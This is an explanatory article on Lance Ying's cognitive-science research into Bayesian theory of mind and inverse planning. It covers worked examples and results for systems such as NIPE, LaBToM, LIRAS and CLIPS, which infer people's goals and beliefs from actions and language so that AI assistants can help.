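# Lance Ying on theory of mind and AI that acts on people's goals and beliefs

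## Lance Ying's research and the method of inverse planning

Lance Ying is a PhD student at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds computational models of how people work out what others want and believe. With various co-authors, including Tan Zhi-Xuan and Joshua Tenenbaum, Ying has also built such models into AI assistants so that they can estimate a person's goal before helping. The work is primarily cognitive science, but it bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people really want, because even a capable system will pursue the wrong goal if it misjudges what a person wants.

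Ying earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Michigan with four majors (computer science, psychology, mathematics and cognitive science), then spent a year in Paris earning a cooking diploma at Le Cordon Bleu. Ying's personal website lists a robot sous-chef for a future restaurant as a long-term aim, and groups the research under three headings: theories of social cognition, cooperative AI assistants, and general human-like intelligence in machines. Tenenbaum, at MIT, and Samuel Gershman, at Harvard, supervise the PhD. According to the website of Gershman's lab, Ying hopes the research will inform the design of agents that can work with people and learn from them in the real world. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) still listed both MIT and Harvard as Ying's affiliations in July 2026.

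### Goals and beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as goals and beliefs to someone and use them to explain and predict what that person does. Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has "a theory of mind". In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) trace a long controversy to the word "a", which suggests that there can be several such theories and that a child's or a machine's might differ from an adult's.

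An assistant needs to reason about goals and beliefs together. Suppose a person walks up to a box that the assistant knows is empty. If the assistant considers only goals and assumes everyone sees the world as it is, the person seems to want an empty box. A much better explanation is that the person wants something they wrongly think is inside. The assistant can then help by telling them or by fetching the object from wherever it really is. Considering only beliefs would also be inadequate, since knowing that someone thinks there is a hammer in the box does not reveal whether they want a hammer.

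### Running a planner backwards

A planner takes a goal and a map and produces actions. An observer has the map and the actions and wants the goal. Inverse planning recovers it by asking which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a model they could test against human judgements, using Bayes' rule:

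$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(g)\,P(\text{actions} \mid g)$$

P(g) is the prior, the probability of goal g before anyone has acted. P(actions | g) is the likelihood, the probability that a person pursuing g would take these actions. Multiplying the two for each goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. Bayesian theory of mind is the view that people do something like this when they interpret one another's actions.

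The likelihood needs a model of how people act. The usual choice is the Boltzmann policy, which gives the probability that someone in state s with goal g takes action a:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, C_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, C_g(s,a'))}$$

C is the cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal that starts with that action. Actions with a lower C are exponentially more likely, and the rationality parameter β sets how much more likely. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so an observer learns nothing about the goal from watching. When β is large, the person almost always takes the best available step.

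*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does inverse planning from written stories. One of its cases is small enough to work by hand. A gold trophy lies 2 steps east of Alice, a silver one 3 steps south and a bronze one 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south, and the problem is to infer which trophy she wants.

In this example, the grid is open, each of the four possible moves costs 1, and β = 1. As in NIPE, each trophy's prior is proportional to 1/distance. The weights are 1/2 for gold, 1/3 for silver and 1/5 for bronze, or 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19 after rescaling.

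If Alice wants bronze, each step south lies on her shortest route. Any other move adds 2 steps, because she has to undo it. The probability of stepping south is therefore 1/(1 + 3e⁻²) = 0.711, and each of the other three moves has probability 0.096. If she wants silver, each of her first three steps south also has probability 0.711. At the fourth, she is standing on silver's square and all four moves take her one step away from it, so south has probability 0.25. If she wants gold, her first step south lengthens her route and has probability 0.096. After that, north and east both bring her closer to gold, and the probability of south drops to e⁻²/(2 + 2e⁻²) = 0.060.

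| Trophy | Prior weight | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.500 | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Silver | 0.333 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.250 | 0.030 | 0.37 |
| Bronze | 0.200 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.051 | 0.63 |

The first three steps are equally probable whether the person is heading for silver or bronze, so silver keeps the lead it had from being closer, with a probability of about 0.62 to bronze's 0.37. The fourth step puts bronze ahead, because that step is nearly three times as probable if the person is heading for bronze as if they wanted silver and had already reached it. People who read the story also favour bronze.

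The probability of silver stays as high as 0.37 because the model is simplified. Alice has only four moves and must go somewhere even when she has reached her goal, so no value of β raises the probability of bronze above 0.71. If she could also stop and pick up the trophy, walking on would be stronger evidence against silver.

### Tests against human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving through small mazes towards one of three marked goals, paused the animation at chosen points, and asked how likely each goal was. Their best model, which allowed an alien to change goals on the way, correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. But a crude heuristic based only on where the alien last moved did almost as well as the best model, at 0.96.

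Only a small set of trials, those in which the alien's history matters, distinguishes inverse planning from the heuristic. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to goal B. When an alien walked round the wall anyway, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while its latest steps suited both equally well. An alien that wanted B would have used the gap. The heuristic doesn't account for the detour and rated the two goals about the same. The high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the case for inverse planning in this experiment depends on those few trials.

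The aliens knew everything about their maze. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption of full knowledge in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a hungry student leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck in the nearer of two parking spots. A building hides the other spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner, although there was none anywhere in the scene.

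To get this answer, a model has to score desires and beliefs jointly. For each combination, it computes what the student can see from each position, how that changes the student's beliefs, and which moves then make sense. Over 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of desires and 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs. In a version of the model without false beliefs, in which the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. The drop for desires is a practical reason to model both, since it shows that getting beliefs wrong also makes inferences about desires worse. A rival model built on motion cues did about as well on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, people had to guess where hidden food carts stood from the path of someone who could see them. The correlation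 was 0.61 for the motion-cue model and 0.91 for the full model.

Ying still uses this method. In the game that Ying and colleagues built for their 2026 paper, a player must find which of several wizards holds an amulet, and can either search or spend turns watching a character who knows the answer but whose goal is hidden. Their model keeps a posterior over pairs of goals and beliefs for that character, simulates what each pair would lead the character to do next, and keeps watching only while the information is worth the turns it takes. In each of four experiments, the model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated at 0.90 or higher with how long they actually watched. A version that inferred goals and beliefs but ignored the turns lost to waiting watched for too long.

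Chandra and colleagues point out a limit of all these models. Each describes a particular agent in a particular task, and a researcher has specified the walls, the trucks and the possible goals beforehand. None is a model of the general theory that people carry from one situation to the next. Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe helped write both this criticism and the 2009 paper.

### Agents that plan only a little way ahead

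Basic inverse planning takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve the planning problem for every possible goal before judging a single step. This is easy in a maze of 153 squares but much harder in Doors, Keys and Gems, a grid puzzle with around 100,000 states in which keys open doors that block the way to gems.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, got round this by assuming that the observed person does not plan everything either. Their agent searches ahead with a limited budget that varies at random, carries out the partial plan it finds, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a modest number of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person's actions go past the end of it, and gives more weight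 to hypotheses that fit those actions. On the puzzle, this method took under a second per step on average. A standard Bayesian method took about two and a half minutes and still failed to converge.

The new model can also use a blunder as evidence of an agent's goal. In one of the puzzles, an agent needs more keys to reach the blue gem, but spends its only key on the first door in the way and gets stuck. A short-sighted agent who wanted the blue gem might do this under the limited-planning model, so the inference settles on blue when the door opens. In a pilot with eight people and ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed, the model's inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.89. A baseline that used the Boltzmann policy reached 0.51, even though it was given the paths in advance.

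### When people do not act rationally

The method assumes that people act roughly rationally, choosing fairly efficient ways to reach their goals given what they believe. Researchers can exclude some behaviour that violates this assumption from their experiments. In 2017, Baker and colleagues generated 78 food-truck scenarios and left five out of the analysis because the student's behaviour did not fit a rational agent. An assistant working in someone's kitchen would have to deal with such behaviour.

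The Boltzmann policy uses β to allow for mistakes, but it treats them as independent slips, with worse ones less likely. Many human mistakes are connected, though. When a person forgets their house keys, for example, each step they take toward the bus stop makes sense given that they forgot.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed that the Boltzmann model can infer the wrong goal when an agent makes a mistake. In one of their puzzles, an agent heading for a red gem uses up a key and can then no longer reach the gem. Human observers saw at once that it wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model instead shifted probability from the red gem to a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. Under the model's formula, an agent that wants the red gem should almost never take a step that puts it out of reach, so the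 mistake counts as evidence that the agent never wanted it. An assistant that relied on this inference would help the agent get the yellow gem.

The results were similar in a task where agents stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. After an agent had spelled "paer", people still thought it was aiming for "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves from there.

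Alanqary and colleagues modelled the mistakes themselves. They kept the short-sighted planning of 2020 and added occasional slips in carrying out an action and moments when the agent confuses its goal with a similar one. The full model had the best overall correlation with human judgements in both tasks (0.87 and 0.86). Simpler models did slightly better on plain slips, and in the spelling task the Boltzmann model handled bad plans well when they took only a move or two to undo. So β seems adequate for small mistakes, but it fails on irreversible ones, where a person would most have wanted help beforehand.

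Lowering β is only a limited fix, because it makes the observer less likely to misread a blunder but also makes every sensible step weaker evidence. In the 2009 maze data, the fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2, because the changing-goal model can explain a detour as a change of goal instead of treating it as noise.

An observer using a richer model of error may still assume the wrong errors. The same problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person values from how they behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on agents that did not match its assumptions, and measured how often it ranked the true goal as most likely when the agent was three quarters of the way through. In the key puzzle, accuracy was 0.73 for matching agents, 0.79 for five human players, and 0.53 for agents that gave up planning much sooner than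 the model assumed. In the spelling task, it was 0.87 for matching agents, 0.73 for the human players, and 0.43 for agents with a cruder sense of distance to the goal. They attributed part of the drop to behaviour so random that any observer would struggle. The results for people are encouraging, but five players in two toy domains are weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

It is also not always possible to tell from the behaviour which assumption is wrong. Alice may want bronze and be walking efficiently, or she may want silver and have failed to notice it. Choosing between these explanations requires a prior over kinds of mistake as well as over goals, and there is no obvious limit to the kinds of mistake people can make. Alanqary and colleagues mention changing preferences, limited abilities and wrong ideas about how the environment works, all of which other researchers have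 modelled separately.

This matters less than it may seem for a theory of how people read each other. Observers might assume that the people they watch are rational even when they aren't, and a good model of those observers should then make the same assumption. But an assistant has to be right about the person it is helping, not just agree with other observers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues connected this to alignment, arguing that machines will need to understand how people fail to achieve their goals, and not treat failure as a sign that they never wanted those goals.

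Ying's own models stay closer to the simple assumption. The NIPE paper notes that the Boltzmann policy covers only unsystematic departures from the best plan, and uses it because it is a common choice in the field. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a compromise in which the agent has limited time to plan and then picks its actions by a Boltzmann rule, an approach that draws partly on Ying's earlier work. The 2026 social-learning model again treats the observed character as a near-optimal planner.

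## Inferring goals and beliefs with the help of language

Early models of inverse planning needed a researcher to specify the scene and the possible goals, but people often learn these from a few sentences. Since 2023, Ying and co-authors have built systems in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, translates the words into a formal notation and a separate Bayesian engine does the inference.

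### From a story to a goal

NIPE, which Ying and colleagues built in 2023, works on game-show stories like the one about Alice and the three trophies. An LLM translates a sentence such as "the bronze trophy is behind a red door" into a condition on the map, and the program samples a grid map that satisfies it. The LLM also translates sentences about which keys open which doors into rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for specifying when an action is possible and what it changes. It translates Alice's actions into either steps on the grid or subgoals, such as picking up two keys. Inverse planning, which does not use the LLM, then computes the probability that each trophy is Alice's goal.

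The test used 18 stories and 46 participants, who rated each trophy from 1 to 7. NIPE's probabilities correlated at 0.93 with the average ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, given the participants' instructions and asked for ratings directly, reached 0.66 and 0.10. Both were versions from March 2023, so these scores are now only of historical interest. The more lasting finding may be that a version of GPT-3.5, though nearly useless at judging goals itself, translated the stories well enough for NIPE to use.

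The GPT models had particular trouble when a story went against a familiar association. In one group of stories, a key opens any door except one of its own colour. Gold and silver are behind a green door, bronze is behind a red door, and Alice picks up a red key. Her key can't open the red door, so she probably wants gold or silver. GPT-3.5's ratings in this group correlated negatively with people's, as if red keys opened red doors. GPT-4's correlation was close to zero, because its answers fitted the rule in some stories and contradicted it in others. NIPE's code includes the rule, so every route its planner considers obeys it. In the story where Alice walks past silver towards bronze, both GPT models still rated silver as most likely.

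The comparison somewhat favored NIPE. Its translator received two or three worked examples from the same game before each story, while the GPT baselines received no examples and no instruction to reason step by step. Ying and colleagues left step-by-step prompting to future work.

### Sentences about what someone believes

NIPE inferred only goals. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) added beliefs, using a version of Doors, Keys and Gems with keys hidden in boxes. Only the player, not the observer, knows what is in each box. Suppose the player picks up a red key, which only one gem requires, and that gem also requires a blue key. If the player then walks past box 1 without opening it, the blue key is probably not in it, and a sentence such as "the player believes that there is a blue key in box 1" becomes implausible.

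Across 18 scenarios and 100 participants, the model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for belief sentences. A version that modeled the player as simply moving closer to the gem, without fetching keys first, had correlations of 0.17 and 0.04.

People's ratings were less Bayesian in one respect. "A red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements of the boxes than "a red key in box 1", so it should start out more probable, but the ratings didn't reflect this. The model fitted them better when every sentence started at 50% (a correlation of 0.92) than when every arrangement was equally likely (0.86). Ying and colleagues suggest that people call a belief likely only when there is some evidence for it. If so, the ratings measure evidence more than probability, which matters whenever a model is tested by its correlation with ratings.

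This model could represent only true and certain beliefs. The same group's LaBToM (Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind), submitted in 2024 and published in 2025, can also represent a player who is unsure or wrong.

Take the sentence "the player believes the key might be in box 2". An LLM translates it into a notation called the epistemic language of thought, in which it keeps roughly its English structure:

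$$\text{believes}(\text{player},\ \text{might}(\text{key in box 2}))$$

Fixed rules then turn this into a condition on the probability that the player gives to the key being there:

$$P_{\text{player}}(\text{key in box 2}) \ge 0.20$$

The word "might" sets the threshold for the player's confidence at 0.20, a plain "believes" sets it at 0.75, and "must" sets it at 0.95. The player's confidence about the box is itself a probability, which the observer can't see and has to estimate. LaBToM rates the sentence by the observer's probability that the player's confidence reaches the threshold.

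To estimate that confidence, LaBToM scores combinations of goals and beliefs, as the food-truck model did, and updates them after every move.

An invented example, with simplified choices, shows the effect on a sentence. A player stands at a junction, with box 1 two steps to the left and box 2 four steps to the right. The player knows that exactly one box contains a key, which opens the door to a ruby. A pearl lies in the open, further right than box 2. At first, the observer considers both gems equally likely to be the player's goal. The observer also considers three beliefs equally likely, in which the player assigns a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 to the key being in box 2.

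A player who wants the ruby needs 2 steps to try box 1 first or 4 to try box 2 first, plus 6 more if the first box is empty. If the player believes the ruby is in box 2 with probability p, the expected number of steps is 2 + 6p when starting with box 1 and 4 + 6(1 − p) when starting with box 2. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, the player then turns right with probability 0.001 for p = 0.1, 0.12 for p = 0.5 and 0.94 for p = 0.9. A player who wants the pearl turns right with probability 0.98 whatever they believe, because visiting box 1 would waste 4 steps. On reaching box 2, that player opens it with probability 0.12, because opening it would waste 2 steps, while a player who wants the ruby certainly opens it.

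| What has happened | Player wants the ruby | "Believes the key might be in box 2" | "Believes the key is in box 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Player turns right | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Player opens box 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Box 2 is empty | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Turning right is weak evidence about the player's belief, because wanting the pearl would explain it too. When the player stops to open the box, the ruby becomes the more likely goal, and a player who wants the ruby is unlikely to have come this way without expecting to find the key. The probability of both sentences falls to zero once the player sees that the box is empty. The probability of a sentence about the past, "the player believed at the start that the key was in box 2", would stay at 0.75.

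In a test of LaBToM, 42 people wrote sentences about what players in such puzzles believed, and two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated sentences across 20 scenarios. The full model's correlation with the ratings was 0.76. The earlier model had reached 0.92, but here the sentences were more varied and the beliefs harder to infer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 0.52 with its best prompt.

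Two simplified versions of the model help show what the 0.76 correlation depends on. The first assumed that the player knew everything, and its correlation fell to 0.10. Such a player gives every statement a probability of 0 or 1, so "might", "believes" and "must" all become true or false together, and the player never has a reason to look in an empty box. The second left out planning, and its correlation was 0.40. An observer can infer some of the player's beliefs from what the player has seen, but can infer what the player expects to find in an unopened box mainly from which way they choose to go.

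The LLM was also much more accurate when it translated sentences into the intermediate notation, the epistemic language of thought (0.91), than when it had to write the lower-level probability conditions directly (0.42). The LLM has much less to get wrong in the higher-level notation because it can keep "might" as a word and leave the arithmetic to the rules.

LaBToM's designers acknowledge that the thresholds are too rigid, since the meaning of words like "might" depends on context. A 5% chance could be enough for someone to say that a bridge might collapse, but perhaps not that a key might be in a box. They also note that the model leaves out the role of justification in knowledge. If a player guesses correctly that the key is in box 2, many people would say the player didn't know it, however confident the player was.

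A more practical limit is that LaBToM enumerates the possible beliefs, and their number grows very quickly. Suppose each of three boxes can be empty or contain a red or a blue key. That makes 27 arrangements, and a belief assigns a probability to each. Even if those probabilities can only be multiples of one third, there are 3,654 possible beliefs. A fourth box raises the number to 91,881, not counting the possible goals.

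LaBToM also needs someone to provide the sentence. It can rate "the player thinks the key is in box 2", but it doesn't explain why an onlooker would mention that belief rather than one of the player's many others. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that people prefer to attribute beliefs that explain the behaviour well, and examined how far accuracy, informativeness and causal relevance account for the choice.

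### Building the model on the spot

In LaBToM, a researcher still has to write the rules of the puzzle. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an AI model too. Their system, LIRAS, starts from written instructions and a series of video frames. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight Google model that can process images, to turn the instructions into PDDL rules. Gemini then specifies the agent, including its possible goals, what it can see and which actions may take more effort. If the agent can see everything, the agent model leaves out beliefs. Next, LIRAS goes through each frame square by square, lists the objects, and works out which action leads from one frame to the next. Finally, a Bayesian engine does inverse planning with the model built in the earlier steps.

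Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on the 2017 food-truck scenarios and on a task in which people judge how hard each kind of terrain is for an astronaut to cross and how much the astronaut values packages along the way. They also tested it on Doors, Keys and Gems with several different rules for the keys, and on a version in which two players work together to get one gem. The table gives correlations with human judgements for LIRAS, for a version in which Gemini answered from the same code without the Bayesian engine, and for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

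| Judgement | LIRAS | Without the engine | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Keys, one per door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Keys, two per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Keys, reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Keys, for doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
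| Keys, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

o3 had a higher correlation than LIRAS on three of the nine judgements, so the abstract's claim that LIRAS outperforms state-of-the-art models across all domains is a little too strong. LIRAS's correlations varied much less from one judgement to another, though. On the key puzzles, its judgements matched the average person's about as closely as could be expected, given that two halves of the human sample correlated with each other at only 0.73 to 0.80.

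The middle column is the best evidence for the engine, because Gemini had already written a usable model of the situation and still couldn't draw the right conclusions from it. However, this finding covers only one small model, and the study didn't give the same code to o3.

In one pair of trials, changing the written rules changed which goals people inferred from the same moves. A player in a maze with four gems walks up and turns right, towards a blue key. If each key works only once, people think the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem could use closer keys on the left. If keys are reusable, the same blue key also opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally. LIRAS made the same shift, but with reusable keys, all the baselines rated B alone as the most likely goal.

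The food-truck model that Baker and colleagues wrote by hand fitted judgements of desires better (0.91, on slightly fewer scenarios) than the one LIRAS builds automatically, but did no better on beliefs. LIRAS also gets more help than a person would need. Its instructions list the available actions and the size of the grid, and have to specify, for example, that people can't walk through buildings. Because it reads a scene square by square, it can't deal with continuous space. Ying and colleagues say that it also can't yet handle competition between agents.

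In 2026, Chandra and colleagues tried a related design and described LIRAS as a more sophisticated demonstration of the same idea. Their LLM writes its models in memo, a programming language with built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". The general principles of rational action and belief are part of the language, so the LLM doesn't have to program them for each new problem. In one example, Travis lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus. The LLM lists the campuses and the ways of getting there, and the memo program infers that the friend probably isn't at Irvine, which is close enough to drive to.

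The inference in this example is explicit, so anyone can check it. But the LLM also made up the numbers that the inference depends on, giving a flight to Berkeley a value of 5 and a flight to Irvine a value of −2. If those numbers were bad, the program would give a wrong answer even though its inference was correct. LIRAS would have the same problem if Gemini wrote bad rules or goals for it.

### Keeping the reasoning inside the language model

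*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which Ying also co-authored, takes nearly the opposite approach and uses no planner or PDDL. Its method, thought-tracing, follows the outline of Bayesian inference, with an LLM carrying out every part in ordinary language. The LLM divides a story into steps and notes what the character perceives at each one. It writes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking and updates them as the story continues. To weight them, it rates how likely the character's next action would be under each hypothesis, on a six-point scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program drops weak hypotheses, copies strong ones, and adds a summary of the character's thoughts to the story before the LLM answers questions about it.

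This improved most scores on four sets of test questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on a reworded set of classic false-belief stories rose from 60% to 76%. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, and a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4o's score on FANToM rose from 11% to 42%, and to 55% when it also reasoned step by step.

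Most of the benefit seems to come from tracking what the character has seen. Three models lost 13 to 20 percentage points on the false-belief stories without that step, but only 2 to 4 without the weights, which correspond to the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

The fourth set, MMToM-QA, is about a person searching a home for an object, and is the closest to the tasks that inverse planning was designed for. When Kim and colleagues added thought-tracing alone, all four ordinary LLMs they tested got better at questions about the person's beliefs and worse at questions about the person's goal. Llama 3.3's accuracy on goals fell from 43% to 28%. Kim and colleagues checked the errors by hand and found that the models tended to guess that the person was looking for an object they had repeatedly come across during the search. An inverse planner would infer that the person was not looking for that object,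 because someone who wanted it would have picked it up and stopped searching.

Kim and colleagues accept that explicit models are still more reliable in closed settings, where the objects and actions are known in advance. But thought-tracing can be used on a much wider range of text. A conversation in FANToM has no map or fixed list of moves, so an inverse planner couldn't be used on it until a person or another model supplied them.

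## Assistants that infer what a person wants before helping

An assistant has to act on its estimate of what a person wants. A request such as "Can you pass me the red key?" is evidence about the person's goal, but people leave out details they expect to be clear from context, such as which red key they mean. The assistants that Ying and co-authors have built use both words and movements as evidence to infer the person's plan, which helps fill in the missing details.

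### Requests as part of a shared plan

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) began with an onlooker watching a team. They adapted Doors, Keys and Gems for two players, a principal who has the goal and a robot assistant. Either player can fetch keys, open doors and hand keys to the other, but only the principal may pick up gems. The onlooker has to infer which of four gems the team wants.

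A complete model of this would be complicated. The assistant may not know the goal at first, so the observer would have to track what the assistant thinks the principal wants, while the principal chooses words based on how the assistant will interpret them. Ying and colleagues avoided this recursive reasoning by treating the pair as one group agent, with a single goal g and a joint plan π for both players. Taken literally, this is odd, since two players who already share a plan have no need to talk. The researchers defend it as an approximation that means the observer doesn't have to represent each mind separately.

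For each gem, the model works out the cheapest joint plan and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, then scores how likely someone with those actions in mind would be to utter the instruction u. That score enters Bayes' rule next to the likelihood of both players' moves:

$$P(g \mid u, \text{moves}) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g)\,P(\text{moves} \mid \pi_g)$$

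In one maze, the principal can reach the green gem alone, the red gem is near a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are near a blue door. If the principal asks the robot to unlock the blue door, the yellow and blue gems become the most likely goals before anyone has moved.

The experiment used 20 scenarios and 120 participants, half of whom saw the instructions. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. At the start, the model gave the true goal an average probability of 0.64 with instructions and 0.25 without, which is chance among four gems. People's averages were 0.51 and 0.23. By the end, the model reached 0.99 and 0.98, so the instructions mainly helped it identify the goal sooner.

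The judgements of a model that ignored the instructions still correlated at 0.87 with those of people who had seen them, probably because the moves had already revealed the goal by many of the later judgement points. The probabilities at the start are therefore better evidence for the language component than the overall correlation. Ying and colleagues also noticed that the inference could go wrong if the human stood idle for a few steps.

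### From a request to an action

In CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), the assistant is the onlooker. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues describe it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), on which Zhi-Xuan and Ying are equal first authors.

CLIPS assumes that the principal chooses a goal, works out a joint plan for both players, and follows it according to a Boltzmann policy. At any step, the principal may also speak by looking ahead in the plan, choosing a few salient actions at random, and putting them into words.

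The assistant runs this process backwards. For each goal, it lists the commands that the joint plan could have produced, and an LLM scores how well each command accounts for the words. The assistant combines these scores with the likelihood of the principal's moves to get a posterior over goals. It then takes the action a with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid \text{evidence})\,Q_g(a)$$

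Here Q is the cost of reaching goal g if the assistant starts with action a. Because CLIPS judges help by the goal, it can do more than the principal literally asks. In one puzzle the principal asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In a simulated home, the principal puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to work out that this means three of each.

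When the assistant infers what the principal wants, it must not count its own moves as evidence, though an onlooker can count both players' moves. Suppose the principal wants either a gem they can reach alone or one behind a door that the robot should open, and the robot has waited for three steps. At each step, a robot following the joint plan would wait with probability 0.8 if the principal wanted the first gem and 0.2 if they wanted the second (invented numbers). A robot that took its own waiting as evidence would multiply the odds of the first gem by (0.8/0.2)³ = 64, conclude that the principal doesn't need help, and keep waiting.

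The robot chose to wait, though, so its waiting is not evidence about the principal. CLIPS treats the assistant's moves as interventions, using the do-operator, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for a variable set from outside. It updates only on what the principal says and does. The assistant's moves still matter indirectly, because they change the situation the principal responds to.

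Minimising expected cost also lets CLIPS help before it is sure of the goal. In a puzzle that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues label "safe assistance", the principal asks the robot to unlock a red door. There are two red doors, and only one leads to both of the gems that the principal might want. As an invented example, suppose the principal is equally likely to want either gem. The door to both gems costs 10 whichever one the principal wants, while the other door costs 6 for one gem and 20 for the other. The expected costs are 10 and 13, so the robot opens the door to both gems. It would switch only if the probability that the principal wants the gem with a cost of 6 rose above 0.71.

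CLIPS is "safe" only to the extent that its cost function penalizes mistakes, and in these puzzles a mistake wastes only time and effort. If the bad outcome had a cost of 12 instead of 20, the other door would have an expected cost of 9, and the robot would choose it despite the risk.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 grid problems and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator. They compared it with versions that used only the instruction or only the moves, with a literal reading of the instruction, and with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS.

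| Method | True goal, grid | True goal, home | Plan length, grid | Plan length, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading | – | – | 1.54 to 1.55 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | – | – | – |

The two "true goal" columns give the average probability assigned to the right goal. This average can't reach 1 because some problems are deliberately consistent with several goals. CLIPS achieved the principal's goal 1.26 to 1.68 times as fast as the baselines. On the grid problems, 100 people also judged which gem the principal wanted and which keys or doors the robot should deal with. CLIPS's answers correlated with their average ratings at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help.

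The comparison with GPT-4V means little now, because the model dates from 2023 and was given only the last frame of each animation, while people watched all of it. Comparing CLIPS with its own stripped-down versions is more informative, since it shows that neither the words nor the moves alone were enough.

The speed results have a different weakness, because no real person received the robot's help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a simulated principal that followed a plan to the true goal and replanned jointly if the robot got in the way. It started working alone once random behaviour explained the robot's moves ten times better than the joint plan did. The simulated principal therefore planned much as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also kept its estimate of the goal fixed once it began to help, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would correct a wrong estimate.

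### Deciding when to speak

CLIPS never asks the principal what they want, even when asking would be the best move. In the two-door example, suppose a question has a cost of 1. The robot could then open the better door for whichever gem the principal named, at a cost of 6 or 10. The expected total cost would be 9, compared with 10 for opening the shared door without asking.

CLIPS can't ask questions, and adding them to its actions wouldn't be enough. To save computation, it estimates each action's cost as if the goal will be known from the next step onwards. A step spent doing nothing would therefore also score 9 if it cost 1. To value questions properly, an assistant would have to plan over its own future beliefs, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave to later work.

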